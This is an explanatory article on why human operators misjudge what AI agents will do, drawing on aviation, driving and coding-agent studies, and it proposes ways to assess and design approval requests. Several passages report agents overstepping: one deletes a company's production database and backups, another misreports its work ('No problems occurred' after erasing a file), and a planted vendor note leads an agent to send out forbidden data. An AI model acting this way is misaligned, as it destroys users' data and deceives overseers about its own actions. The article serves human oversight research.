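# How operators misjudge what AI agents' actions will do under time pressure, and how to prevent it

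## What the operator has to judge, and how the judgement goes wrong

In human supervisory control, a person directs and watches an automated system instead of running the machinery by hand. Pilots do this while the autopilot flies, and so do control-room staff in power plants. In the last few years many programmers have begun to do it too, with software that edits files and runs commands on their computers. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define supervisory control as a process in which the operator from time to time gives a computer commands and receives feedback from it, while the computer acts on the task.

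An agent is an automated system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Examples include an autopilot and a software agent built on a language model, an AI system that generates text and can issue commands through other programs. The operator is the person who supervises the agent and can approve, refuse, correct or stop its actions. To do this well, the operator has to judge what an action will do before it takes effect.

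Aviation has a long record of that judgement failing. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. It also cites a review that puts poor understanding of the automation and poor visibility of its behaviour among the biggest factors in such accidents. Both studies looked at things that went wrong, so they don't show how often pilots misread a working autopilot.

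In an invented example, a maintenance agent on a hospital's servers searches for disk space during an outage so that the patient-records system can restart. It sends the operator a request to delete a storage volume, a section of disk that the servers treat as a separate drive. The request gives the volume's name and size and describes it as unused. The operator has buttons to allow or refuse the deletion and a 30-second countdown. Because the agent is in a special outage mode, it goes ahead if the countdown ends without an answer.

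An approval request is a message like this one, in which an agent pauses and asks the operator to allow or refuse an action. The action's effect is what it changes in the world, as distinct from the command or the agent's description of it. The expectation is what the operator believes the action will do. A misjudgement is a difference between expectation and effect that is large enough to change the right decision. If the operator expects the deletion to free 400 gigabytes and it frees 380, the difference is too small to count. If the volume holds the night's medication orders, the operator should have refused. An operator who refuses a harmless deletion and prolongs the outage has also misjudged the action.

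The time budget runs from the first sign of an action to the last moment when the operator can still prevent or reverse its effect. In the hospital, it is the half-minute on the countdown, assuming nobody can restore a deleted volume. An operator is under time pressure when the time budget is shorter than the time they need to judge with normal care. Half a minute is plenty for someone who set up the volume last week, but far too little for someone who has to find out which systems write to it.

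### From the command to its effect

Cummings and colleagues reproduce a diagram by Sheridan that shows the steps between a decision and its result. The operator works the controls, the controls pass commands to a computer, and the computer drives the actuators that act on the task. Sensors measure the task, and the computer turns their readings into a display. In the hospital, the operator presses a button to give permission, the agent issues a delete command, the storage system carries it out, and any program still using the volume loses its data. The operator sees the button and the display and has to infer everything in between.

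The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is the standard case of a display that showed a command instead of its effect. The President's Commission found that a relief valve opened correctly when pressure rose but failed to close when pressure fell, so the reactor lost coolant. The control room had an indicator light for this valve, added after a similar incident a year earlier. According to the Commission, the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The light contributed to the confusion, but the Commission also blamed deficient training, and Cummings and colleagues mention hundreds of alarms in a short period and the lack of any instrument for the coolant level in the core.

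With software agents, the same gap exists both before and after the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and found that approval requests show the command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The agent's own account afterwards is less reliable than checking the files. In one report, the agent stated "No problems occurred" just after it had erased a file, and in 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

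### Noticing, understanding and projecting

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things in the surroundings, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is predicting what state they will soon be in. The hospital operator perceives the request and the countdown, comprehends that the agent wants space for the records system, and projects what the servers will look like once the volume is gone. An operator can get the first two right and still get the projection wrong, and the decision to allow or refuse the request depends on the projection.

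*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) calls accurate projection the hallmark of a skilled expert. It also describes a loop in which a decision leads to an action, the action changes the situation, and the person has to perceive the new situation. This is harder for an operator who supervises an agent, because many of the changes come from actions the operator did not choose. The National Academies accordingly list an AI system's projected actions among the topics that research on human awareness of such systems should cover.

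To project what a system will do, people rely on a mental model, an internal picture of how it works. Endsley argues that this model is hard to form for systems based on machine learning, because they have no distinct rules a user could inspect, and hard to keep accurate, because their behaviour can change as they learn. Users then build a model from experience, and it is often wrong. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 cases from an incident reporting system, includes her list of errors at each level. The projection errors on the list are a missing or incomplete mental model and extending a current trend too far. An operator who has watched the agent delete nine empty volumes tonight and assumes the tenth is also empty has made the second error.

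Researchers disagree about how far the theory can be relied on. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, while Cummings and colleagues report that the correlation is debated and that some ways of measuring awareness may disturb the task. The three levels are useful here mainly for identifying where a judgement failed. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies that Endsley describes, people's ratings of their own awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures of it, so an operator's assurance that the request was clear is weak evidence that it was.

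### Four kinds of misjudgement

Operators can misjudge an agent's action in four ways that need different remedies. The table gives an example of each from the invented hospital.

| Misjudgement | What the operator expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong effect | Deleting the volume frees disk space and does nothing else | The pharmacy system loses the night's medication orders |
| Wrong scope | The deletion removes one set of data | It also removes the backups, which sit on the same volume |
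| Wrong mode | The agent waits for an answer, as on ordinary days | In outage mode the agent deletes the volume when the half-minute ends |
| Wrong belief about the control | "Refuse" stops the deletion | "Refuse" only closes the message, and the agent issues the command anyway |

Each part of an agent's request can look acceptable even when the action would produce a result the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains data the user did not allow the agent to send. In a test with short conventional requests of this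 general sort, 20 volunteers allowed 66 of the 120 that broke a restriction. Allowing such a request is called an unsafe approval. The short requests showed neither the restriction nor the agent's earlier steps, so the figure reflects missing information at least as much as poor judgement.

An error of scope is a misjudgement of how far an action reaches. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent used an access token created for managing web domains. The founder, Jer Crane, said he had no idea that the token also allowed the deletion of storage volumes. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, though Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Nobody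 received an approval request, so Crane's misjudgement came earlier, when he stored the token. The agent wrote the often quoted admission of having guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, although Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, at one point attributes it to Crane. Zhong and colleagues count 50 cases of "wrong scope", but they mean that the agent did more than the task required, whatever the user expected, so these cases are not necessarily misjudgements by the user.

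A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. According to Cummings and colleagues, the Patriot air-defence missile has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, the missile launches unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds, so the same inaction that would prevent a launch in semi-automatic mode allows it. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and, days later, a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues link these friendly-fire incidents to the automatic mode, false targets on the radar screen, and a veto period too short to sort them out. They do not claim that crews mistook one mode for the other, so the case shows how much the effect of an operator's inaction depends on the mode, but not how often operators confuse modes.

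Beliefs about one's own controls are the easiest to overlook, because they can be wrong even when the operator understands the agent perfectly. A control mapping is the rule that links each movement or press of a control to what the machine then does. A compatible mapping matches what people do without instruction, such as moving a lever up to raise an arm. Buttons on a screen also have mappings. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a permission request from the coding agent Codex in which one answer allows the edit and also turns off further questions about the same editing command. An operator who presses it to get through a single edit also approves later uses of that command.

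### Not looking, and accepting the risk

Many harmful actions go ahead without the operator misjudging them. Zhong and colleagues found that the user's review, or the lack of it, was a contributing factor in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, with a few reports fitting both descriptions. The researchers write that people who switch off approval requests accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. These users form no expectation about the particular deletion that later does the damage, so they don't misjudge its effect. Misjudgement is more likely in the 31 cases with uninformative requests. The sample consists of public complaints and security reports, so these proportions may not hold for ordinary use.

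Pressing "allow" without reading the request is a separate problem. It can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or from the number of requests. The log shows "allowed" whether the operator never read the request, read it and took a gamble, or read it carefully and was mistaken. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know what the operator expected before the effect became visible. A clearer request may help the mistaken operator, but it can't help one who has switched requests off.

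### Half a second and half a minute

The evidence on these questions comes from laboratory tasks, mining machines, vehicles, aircraft and control rooms, and since 2025 also from software agents built on language models. Operators use their time differently across these fields. Someone at the levers of a machine may have half a second to respond to a signal, most of which is taken up by seeing the signal and choosing a movement. Habit and the layout of the controls then strongly affect the response, and a delay of two tenths of a second can matter. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much the request displayed, so a delay that short hardly matters. The decision depends instead on whether the operator finds the relevant fact and connects it with the others. If the fact is not on the screen, more time helps only if the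 operator can look for it elsewhere.

Cummings and colleagues describe supervisory control as a shift from skill-based behaviour, such as steering by hand, to knowledge-based behaviour, such as planning. That distinction is a reason to be cautious about applying a result on reaction times to a reading task. It does not measure how much of the result still applies, but some of it probably does. The hospital operator who has spent 28 seconds reading and decides to refuse has two seconds left to find the right button, so the task then resembles the one at the levers. The Patriot operator has 15 seconds, but that task is closer to the hospital operator's than to the one in the mine, because the work is to find out whether a target is real.

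Anyone who sets up or assesses the supervision of an agent can work in an order where each step builds on the one before. The first step is to establish what operators expect the agent to do, because nobody can recognise a misjudgement without knowing this. The next is to examine the machine's modes and displays, where many wrong expectations start, and then the time that operators have. The controls come after that, followed by the approval requests, whose length has to fit the time available. Training then deals with the problems that design hasn't solved. Testing comes last and includes the seeded test, in which the assessor places known harmful actions among ordinary ones and counts how many the operator catches.

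## Find out what operators expect the agent to do

Operators can base their expectations on what they were taught, what the agent has done before, how a person would act, or what they would do themselves. In the invented hospital, the operator may have read in a manual that the maintenance agent deletes only unused volumes, or may have watched it delete nine empty ones that night. They may assume that it asked the pharmacy first, as a colleague would, or that it looked for backups, as they always do. Any of these can lead the operator to press "allow" when they shouldn't, but a better manual won't help an operator who was relying on having seen the agent delete nine empty volumes.

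Most evidence on operators' expectations comes from drivers of partly automated cars and from laboratory tasks with levers, buttons and robot hands. Studies of language models are newer, and some test whether people can predict a model's answers rather than what an agent will do to files or accounts.

### Instruction, experience and analogy

In a presentation on partly automated driving, SAE International (2018) divides drivers' expectations into direct and indirect ones. Drivers form direct expectations by test-driving or owning the car, and indirect ones from news reports, articles and blogs before they have used the technology. New operators of any agent are likely to arrive with indirect expectations that nobody in the organisation gave them.

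Operators also carry over expectations from other systems. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), everyone who evaluated a personal agent already used language models often. One said she would find the agent's proposed actions helpful but doubted, from past experience, that it could carry them out. The researchers warn that ratings of proposed actions may reflect people's existing beliefs about AI as well as the quality of the proposals.

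People who have never used an agent have less experience on which to base their expectations. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users generally did not know what an agent would do with a request, and they hesitated because it might do far more than they wanted. The paper calls this "prompt gambling". Some participants gradually stopped treating the agent as a tool that needs structured instructions, and one came to see it "as if it were an administrative assistant".

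The comparison with an assistant is useful as long as the agent's weaknesses resemble a person's. Someone who can research and write a good presentation from a one-line request can usually also tell a draft folder from the company archive, but an agent that can write the presentation may still confuse the folders. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) measured how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its ability on others. It found that people generalise in predictable ways that don't match the models' real abilities. As a result, when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it. People may come to trust the stronger model with tasks it can't do, because it makes fewer of the early mistakes that would put them off a weaker one.

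### Predicting machines and predicting people

People may also anticipate an action by imagining how they would do it themselves. According to one theory, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the movement's effects, and uses the same mechanism to anticipate other people's movements. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments on whether people can also anticipate machines' actions this way.

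Some of the clearest evidence that people anticipate machines less well than they anticipate other people comes from tennis. Expert players react faster than novices to a human opponent, but lose that advantage against a ball machine. A laboratory task gives similar evidence. Participants press a right-hand key whenever a green circle appears on either side of a screen, while a partner responds to red ones. They respond faster when the green circle appears on their own side, but only when they have a partner, so researchers take the effect as a sign that people keep the partner's action in mind. Sahaï and colleagues found no such effect when a computer took the partner's place.

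In Wohlschläger's lever experiments, which the review describes, pressing a lever set off a tone a quarter of a second later. Participants pressed the lever themselves, watched the experimenter press it, or watched it move on its own, and then estimated when it had moved. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they really were. Psychologists call this intentional binding and use it as an indirect measure of how far someone feels in control. Participants timed the experimenter's presses much like their own, but they placed the automatic movement earlier, further from the tone. In a follow-up, the participants and the experimenter wore rubber gloves, and the lever was fitted with one too. Participants placed the gloved lever's movement closer to the tone than they had the bare lever's, though they still judged it differently from a person's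 press.

These results are uncertain. Two later papers using a similar method found no binding when people watched someone else act. One of them, which varied the delay before the tone, argued that the earlier effect had arisen because the delay was always the same. Brain-imaging studies have also produced conflicting results on whether the brain's predictive system responds when people watch robot arms.

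In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used the timing method in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, had to avoid other traffic at four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer only pointed out the conflict, and the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also set the heading, and at the fourth it engaged the heading too, while the participant only watched. After each trial, participants estimated the time between when the command was engaged and when a message reported the outcome. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds.

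The more the computer did, the longer the interval seemed to participants, and the lower they rated their own part in causing the manoeuvre. At the shortest delay, the level of automation made no significant difference to the interval estimates. The trend held across the three levels that ended in the same button press, so it doesn't depend on the fully automatic condition. That condition isn't quite comparable with the others, because it had no button press and participants timed the interval from a light and a sound.

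Berberian and colleagues measured how much control people felt, not how well they predicted the aircraft, and left it to later research to test whether a stronger feeling of control goes with better performance. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a dot-moving game in which the computer could help players by ignoring their wrong commands. When the game responded with a delay, which made it very hard, players felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. An operator's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that they know what their commands do.

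Whether people respond to a machine as they would to a person can depend on how it moves and how it is described. In *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency*, Khalighinejad, Bahrami and colleagues (2016) analysed 64 people who took turns at a key-pressing task with another person or a human-like robot hand. Watching the partner gradually changed participants' estimates of when their own presses and the tones that followed occurred, and watching the robot hand had a similar effect. A hidden experimenter in a sensor glove controlled the hand, so its movements were in effect a person's. In another experiment in the review, people who watched a humanoid robot lift an object judged its weight as accurately as when a person lifted it, provided the robot's movements varied with weight as a person's do. People took account of a robot partner's actions when the experimenters introduced it as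 an active, intelligent agent, but not when they introduced the same robot as a passive machine.

Very little of this applies directly to an agent that works through text, because the operator has no movement to watch. The tennis result is still a warning that skill in anticipating people may depend on cues that a machine doesn't give. A colleague who is unsure about a deletion may hesitate or ask around, and an experienced manager learns to notice this. An agent's request can have the same wording and layout whether or not the agent has checked anything.

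### What 40 harmless actions are worth

An operator can turn an agent's record into a number. Suppose that every action has the same unknown probability of doing harm, that the actions are independent, and that before the first one the operator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. If *s* of the first *n* actions did harm, the probability that the next one will is

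(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 40 harmless actions, the estimated chance that the next one does harm is 1/42, or 2.4%. If that action does harm, the estimate for the following one rises to 2/43, or 4.7%. The estimate almost doubles, but the operator still expects any given action to be harmless.

Even when any single action is unlikely to be harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action during a shift can be high. On the same assumptions, an operator who has seen 40 harmless actions has a 40/81 chance, or 49%, of seeing at least one harmful action in the next 40.

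The uniform prior is also pessimistic, since it starts from a 50% chance of harm on the first action. An operator with good reason to start at 1% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99) would estimate the chance of harm at 1/140, or 0.7%, after 40 harmless actions, and at 2/141, or 1.4%, if the next action was harmful. The starting point affects the estimate a lot when the record is this short.

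The count of harmless deletions misleads most when the setting has changed. A hospital might have bought either a careful maintenance agent, which finds out which systems use a volume before deleting it, or a careless one, which doesn't. If the careless agent would do harm in one out of five deletions on live servers, it would complete 40 there without harm only about once in 7,500 attempts, so such a run would almost rule it out. Test servers have no medication orders to lose, so either agent would complete 40 harmless deletions there every time, and the hospital couldn't tell from that record which one it had bought.

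An operator who thinks a test action is a tenth as informative as a live one can count the 40 test actions as four live ones. With the uniform prior, the estimate for the first live action is then 1/6, or 17%, instead of 2.4%. If the test actions are uninformative, the estimate is back at 50%. These percentages are too crude to plan with, but they differ only because of how relevant the operator judges the test actions to be, which counting more of them can't settle. Operators face the same judgement about earlier actions when the agent enters another mode, receives a software update or gets access to a new system.

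Failures that depend on circumstances also break the assumption of independence. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of language models working as agents and notes that a score of 75% doesn't show how the other 25% of cases go wrong. Four patterns recurred across models and tasks. Models acted before checking, for instance by guessing how a database was organised; replaced missing items with plausible alternatives; were misled by irrelevant data; and issued malformed commands or got stuck in loops under heavy demands. An agent that replaces missing items may work perfectly until something is missing, so knowing that it does this can be more useful to the operator than knowing its overall failure rate.

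Real operators don't update by this formula. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver described the car braking suddenly from 80 miles an hour to about 40 on an interstate in perfect weather. The driver then stopped using the automation for about a month. A driver has good reason to give more weight to an event that could have caused a crash. A count of uneventful miles treats all harm alike, so it makes this response look like an overreaction. Drivers in the interviews also linked such braking to Tesla's switch from radar to cameras, and if they were right, the miles they had driven with radar were a poor guide to the new system. The drawback of giving up the automation is that the driver gets no further evidence about whether the fear was justified.

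### Drivers who watched the hazard and did not act

A wrong expectation can delay an operator's response even when they are looking straight at the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments with highly reliable automation that still needed supervision. Seventy-six of them supervised the car for half an hour before the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%) drove into the object with their eyes on it.

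*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses and describes the same 76 drives. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation. The car followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 kilometres an hour along a track near Gothenburg. Participants could first see the object from the crest of a hill, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The vehicle ahead then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. The car neither braked nor gave a warning.

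Sixteen of the drivers received written instructions and the other 60 had detailed classroom training. The instructors stressed the system's limits, gave objects in the lane as an example of when to intervene, and explained that drivers could steer or brake at any time. Nobody had told the drivers that the car would handle the situation, yet 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected it to act. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have influenced them more than the instruction did.

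After the event, participants rated how far they had trusted the automation to deal with the object. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but drivers with low trust began to steer earlier, at a median of 1.91 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.10 seconds for those with high trust. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel during the event, and nearly half never started to steer.

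Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. In the comparable groups, drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer significantly earlier. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends on drivers understanding the need to act, and that having their eyes on the hazard and hands on the wheel is not enough.

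Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) applies to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and works to reduce the difference between prediction and sensation. An obstacle grows in the driver's view as the car approaches it. A driver who expects no help treats the growth as an error and steers to correct it. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth, because they predict a moment when the obstacle is close and the car has not yet reacted. By the time that prediction fails, there may be no room left to steer.

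The theory doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that some had kept predicting the movement of the vehicle ahead from moment to moment, while others only monitored the general situation. As support, they cite an earlier analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. So attention before the event seems to matter, even though looking at the object during it was not enough.

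Some of the evidence on trust is weaker than the crash count. Participants rated their trust and reported their expectations after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may be more inclined to say they thought the car would stop. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of cause. The track was empty apart from the lead vehicle, the stationary car was a balloon, and participants knew they were in a study, so the 28% shouldn't serve as an estimate for real traffic, and still less for people who approve requests on a screen.

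Later work supports the general pattern. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers responded to hazards later when they supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed than when they drove themselves. The researchers found one significant difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, which they suspect was due to chance.

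More specific knowledge of how the automation fails may help. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise failures they could predict. Before these failures, the drivers changed how they watched the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when failures came without warning. Everyone had the training, so the comparison can't show how much it helped. The results suggest that drivers can use a forecast of when the automation will fail, whereas the general warning in the Volvo experiments was not enough for many drivers. Telling the hospital operator that "the agent calls a volume unused if nobody has opened it for a day" would help them see which requests to check, which a general warning that "the agent can make mistakes" would not.

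### Predicting what a language model will do

People can become much more confident about a model without getting much better at predicting it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer follow-up questions, with and without the model's explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

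Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question. When the follow-up changed only the wording or the context, participants were right 76% of the time without explanations and at least 80% with them. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Participants were predicting yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. They may have expected the model to account for the reversal when it did not, or to ignore the reversal when it accounted for it, but in either case they were applying a wrong rule rather than guessing.

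The sample is small, the model is old, and it is easier to set up a test of predicting answers than a test of predicting what an agent will do to a server. The result still matters to anyone who plans to include an agent's explanation with its requests, because a team that asked operators only how well they understood the agent would have concluded that these explanations worked.

There is less evidence on how one error by a software agent changes people's later predictions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks survey participants whether they have experienced each of five types of agent failure, what they did or would do to recover immediately, and what they changed or might change in how they work with agents. Asking about recovery and later changes separately is useful because someone can repair the damage without changing what they expect the agent to do. But the answers describe changes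 in practice, and someone may start checking every request without getting better at predicting which one will do harm.

### Asking before the effect is visible

An assessor can find out directly what operators expect by pausing the task, asking what the agent will do next and what effect that will have, and comparing the answers with what happens. The assessor needs a copy or simulation of the system so that a harmful action can finish without doing damage. The pauses should come at ordinary moments as well as risky ones, because operators will otherwise learn that a pause signals a risky action. Some pauses should come just after conditions change, such as before the agent's first action on live data or its first action after an update.

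At each pause, the operator keeps the display they would normally have. Hiding it would test memory, and the purpose here is to learn what they conclude from the information in front of them. The assessor then asks open questions, since "Did you realise that this deletes the backups?" gives the answer away. These would suit the hospital:

| Question | An answer that shows a wrong expectation | What is wrong |
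|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | "It'll restart the records system" | The next action |
| What will be different afterwards, and what will stay the same? | "There'll be more space, and that's all" | The effect |
| What else can this action reach? | "Nothing, the backups are on another volume" | The scope |
| What happens if you do nothing? | "It waits for me" | The mode |
| What happens if you press "refuse"? | "The volume stays" | The belief about the control |

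The operator also states whether they would allow the action and how sure they are, as a percentage. The assessor lets the action run only after the operator has answered. The assessor should then check the system itself to see what the action did, because agents' accounts of what they have done are unreliable. If the operator's expectation was wrong, the assessor decides whether it was wrong by enough to count as a misjudgement.

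Finally, the assessor asks what the expectation was based on. If it came from the manual, the manual needs correcting. If it came from a week without problems, the next step is to check whether that week's conditions still hold. An operator who answers "I'd have checked" is describing what they would do themselves, and needs to know which checks the agent makes.

An overall percentage of correct answers can make an operator's predictions look better than they are. If two of 50 pauses come just before a harmful action, an operator who expects no harm every time is right 96% of the time but predicts neither harmful action. The assessor should therefore report the harmful cases separately, along with how sure the operator was in each. A wrong answer is more worrying when the operator is confident, because an operator in doubt has a reason to look further.

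### What the questions miss

A pause removes the time pressure. An operator who works out during a two-minute pause that the volume might hold pharmacy data might not be able to do so before a 30-second countdown ends. The assessor can limit the time for an answer, but speaking or typing takes up some of it.

Asking operators what they expect can create the expectation the questions are meant to measure. Someone who approves requests without reading them has not considered what else a deletion can affect until an assessor asks. They may then give a sensible answer, which goes on record even though that understanding played no part in their earlier approvals. Repeated questions may also train operators to think about scope and backups. That is useful, but it makes their later answers a poor guide to what colleagues who were never questioned expect. As a precaution, assessors can question only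 some operators and compare both groups' decisions on the same requests.

Asking afterwards avoids the interruption, but the outcome can influence the answer, as it may have done for the drivers who crashed. Watching what people look at avoids both problems but reveals little about what they expect, since those drivers were looking at the object. People's answers can also differ from how they actually move a lever, so asking them can't replace testing the controls.

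The assessor chooses the moments and the questions, so they won't cover a failure that nobody thought of. Open questions help a little, because the answers may reveal assumptions the assessor hadn't considered. If an operator says "I suppose it'll email the pharmacy first," the assessor can check whether the agent can send email.

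## Check the machine's modes and show what it is really doing

If several operators give an assessor the same wrong prediction of what an agent will do, the cause is probably in the agent or its manual. Someone then has to compare the agent's behaviour with what these operators expect, and check whether its displays would show them their mistake in time.

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was counting on. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace such surprises in airliners to an earlier mismatch between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is going to do. A mode error can cause this mismatch: the crew does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Autopilots also change mode without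 a command, based on altitude or other sensor readings, so a pilot can lose track of the mode without pressing anything. According to Woods and Sarter, the danger is greatest when the automation acts without a new instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works, and the displays show little about what will happen next.

Most of the evidence comes from airliners and flight simulators. Comparing a machine's states with an operator's beliefs is a matter of logic, so it works for any machine whose states someone can list, including a software agent. Results about displays apply less well to software agents, because pilots sit in front of their instruments throughout a flight, while an agent's supervisor may have another program open.

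### How late pilots notice

Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movements, such as when it flies past the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. By then, they may have little time to correct the problem.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether 12 airline pilots in a simulator would notice that the aircraft was in the wrong descent mode. The pilots flew landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent, and monitored them on a head-up display and the instrument panel. During one approach, an experimenter instead engaged vertical-speed mode, which holds a rate of descent, and the aircraft sank rapidly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent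 until the aircraft was well off the path. With so few pilots, the true share could be from about 55% to 95%. Because the experimenter chose the wrong mode, the result shows how hard the error is to notice but not how often pilots make it.

Pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation when they flew full simulated missions on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its day (*Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods, 2000). There also seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the aircraft does more by itself and its functions are more closely linked.

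Pilots understand some parts of an aircraft's automation much better than others. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, 19% to 86% of the explanations were complete and correct. Explaining an event is not the same as predicting it in flight, but the parts that pilots explain worst are a sensible place to start looking for design faults.

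### The Interflug incident of 1991

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot with 109 people on board. At 1,550 feet, the controller told the crew to break off the landing and climb, because another aircraft or vehicle was blocking the runway. The pilots pressed the go-around buttons on the thrust levers to start the climb and raised the landing gear. On the controller's instructions, they also lowered the climb's target altitude from 3,580 to 1,640 feet.

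The autopilot began a normal climb. After 41 seconds, the captain felt the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing this switched the autopilot off. The autopilot stayed on and responded to the force by moving the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to pitch the nose up while the captain was pushing it down.

After the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the pilots' continued force on the column disconnected the autopilot. They didn't notice and kept pushing despite visual and audible alerts. With its engines at take-off thrust, the aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It dived to 1,487 feet, climbed to 5,787 feet and stalled again. It stalled four times in just over six minutes. The pilots regained control only after reducing thrust and unintentionally changing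 the stabiliser setting. Nobody was hurt.

The German investigators found no technical fault. They concluded that the pilots did not understand the autopilot's logic during a go-around and did not know that they had to press a button to switch it off. Both pilots had thousands of hours of experience, but mostly on an older turboprop. Only 730 of the captain's 6,399 hours were on the A310.

From the moment he pushed the column, the captain wrongly believed the autopilot was off. When it disconnected, his belief became true, but the stabiliser was by then too far out of position for that to help. Comparing only "autopilot on" with "autopilot off" would miss this, so the analysis also has to cover the stabiliser. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, an automatic system also moved the stabiliser against the pilots' efforts.

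### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a systematic way to find differences between how a machine behaves and how its operator expects it to behave. An analyst writes down the states the machine can be in and the events that move it from one state to another, then does the same for the operator's simplified model. The analyst starts the two models in matching states and applies every possible event to both at once. Wherever the models' predictions differ, the machine may surprise the operator, and the analyst can reproduce the problem by repeating the events that led to it.

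In an invented example, the hospital's maintenance agent asks for approval before each deletion in its "ask" mode and deletes without asking in its "always allow" mode. An operator tired of requests presses "always allow", believing that the permission ends with the task, but it lasts until someone switches it off in the settings.

| Event | What the agent does | What the operator believes it does |
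|---|---|---|
| The operator presses "always allow" on a request | Changes from "ask" to "always allow" | The same |
| The task ends | Stays in its current state | Returns to "ask" |
| The operator switches the permission off in the settings | Returns to "ask" | The same |

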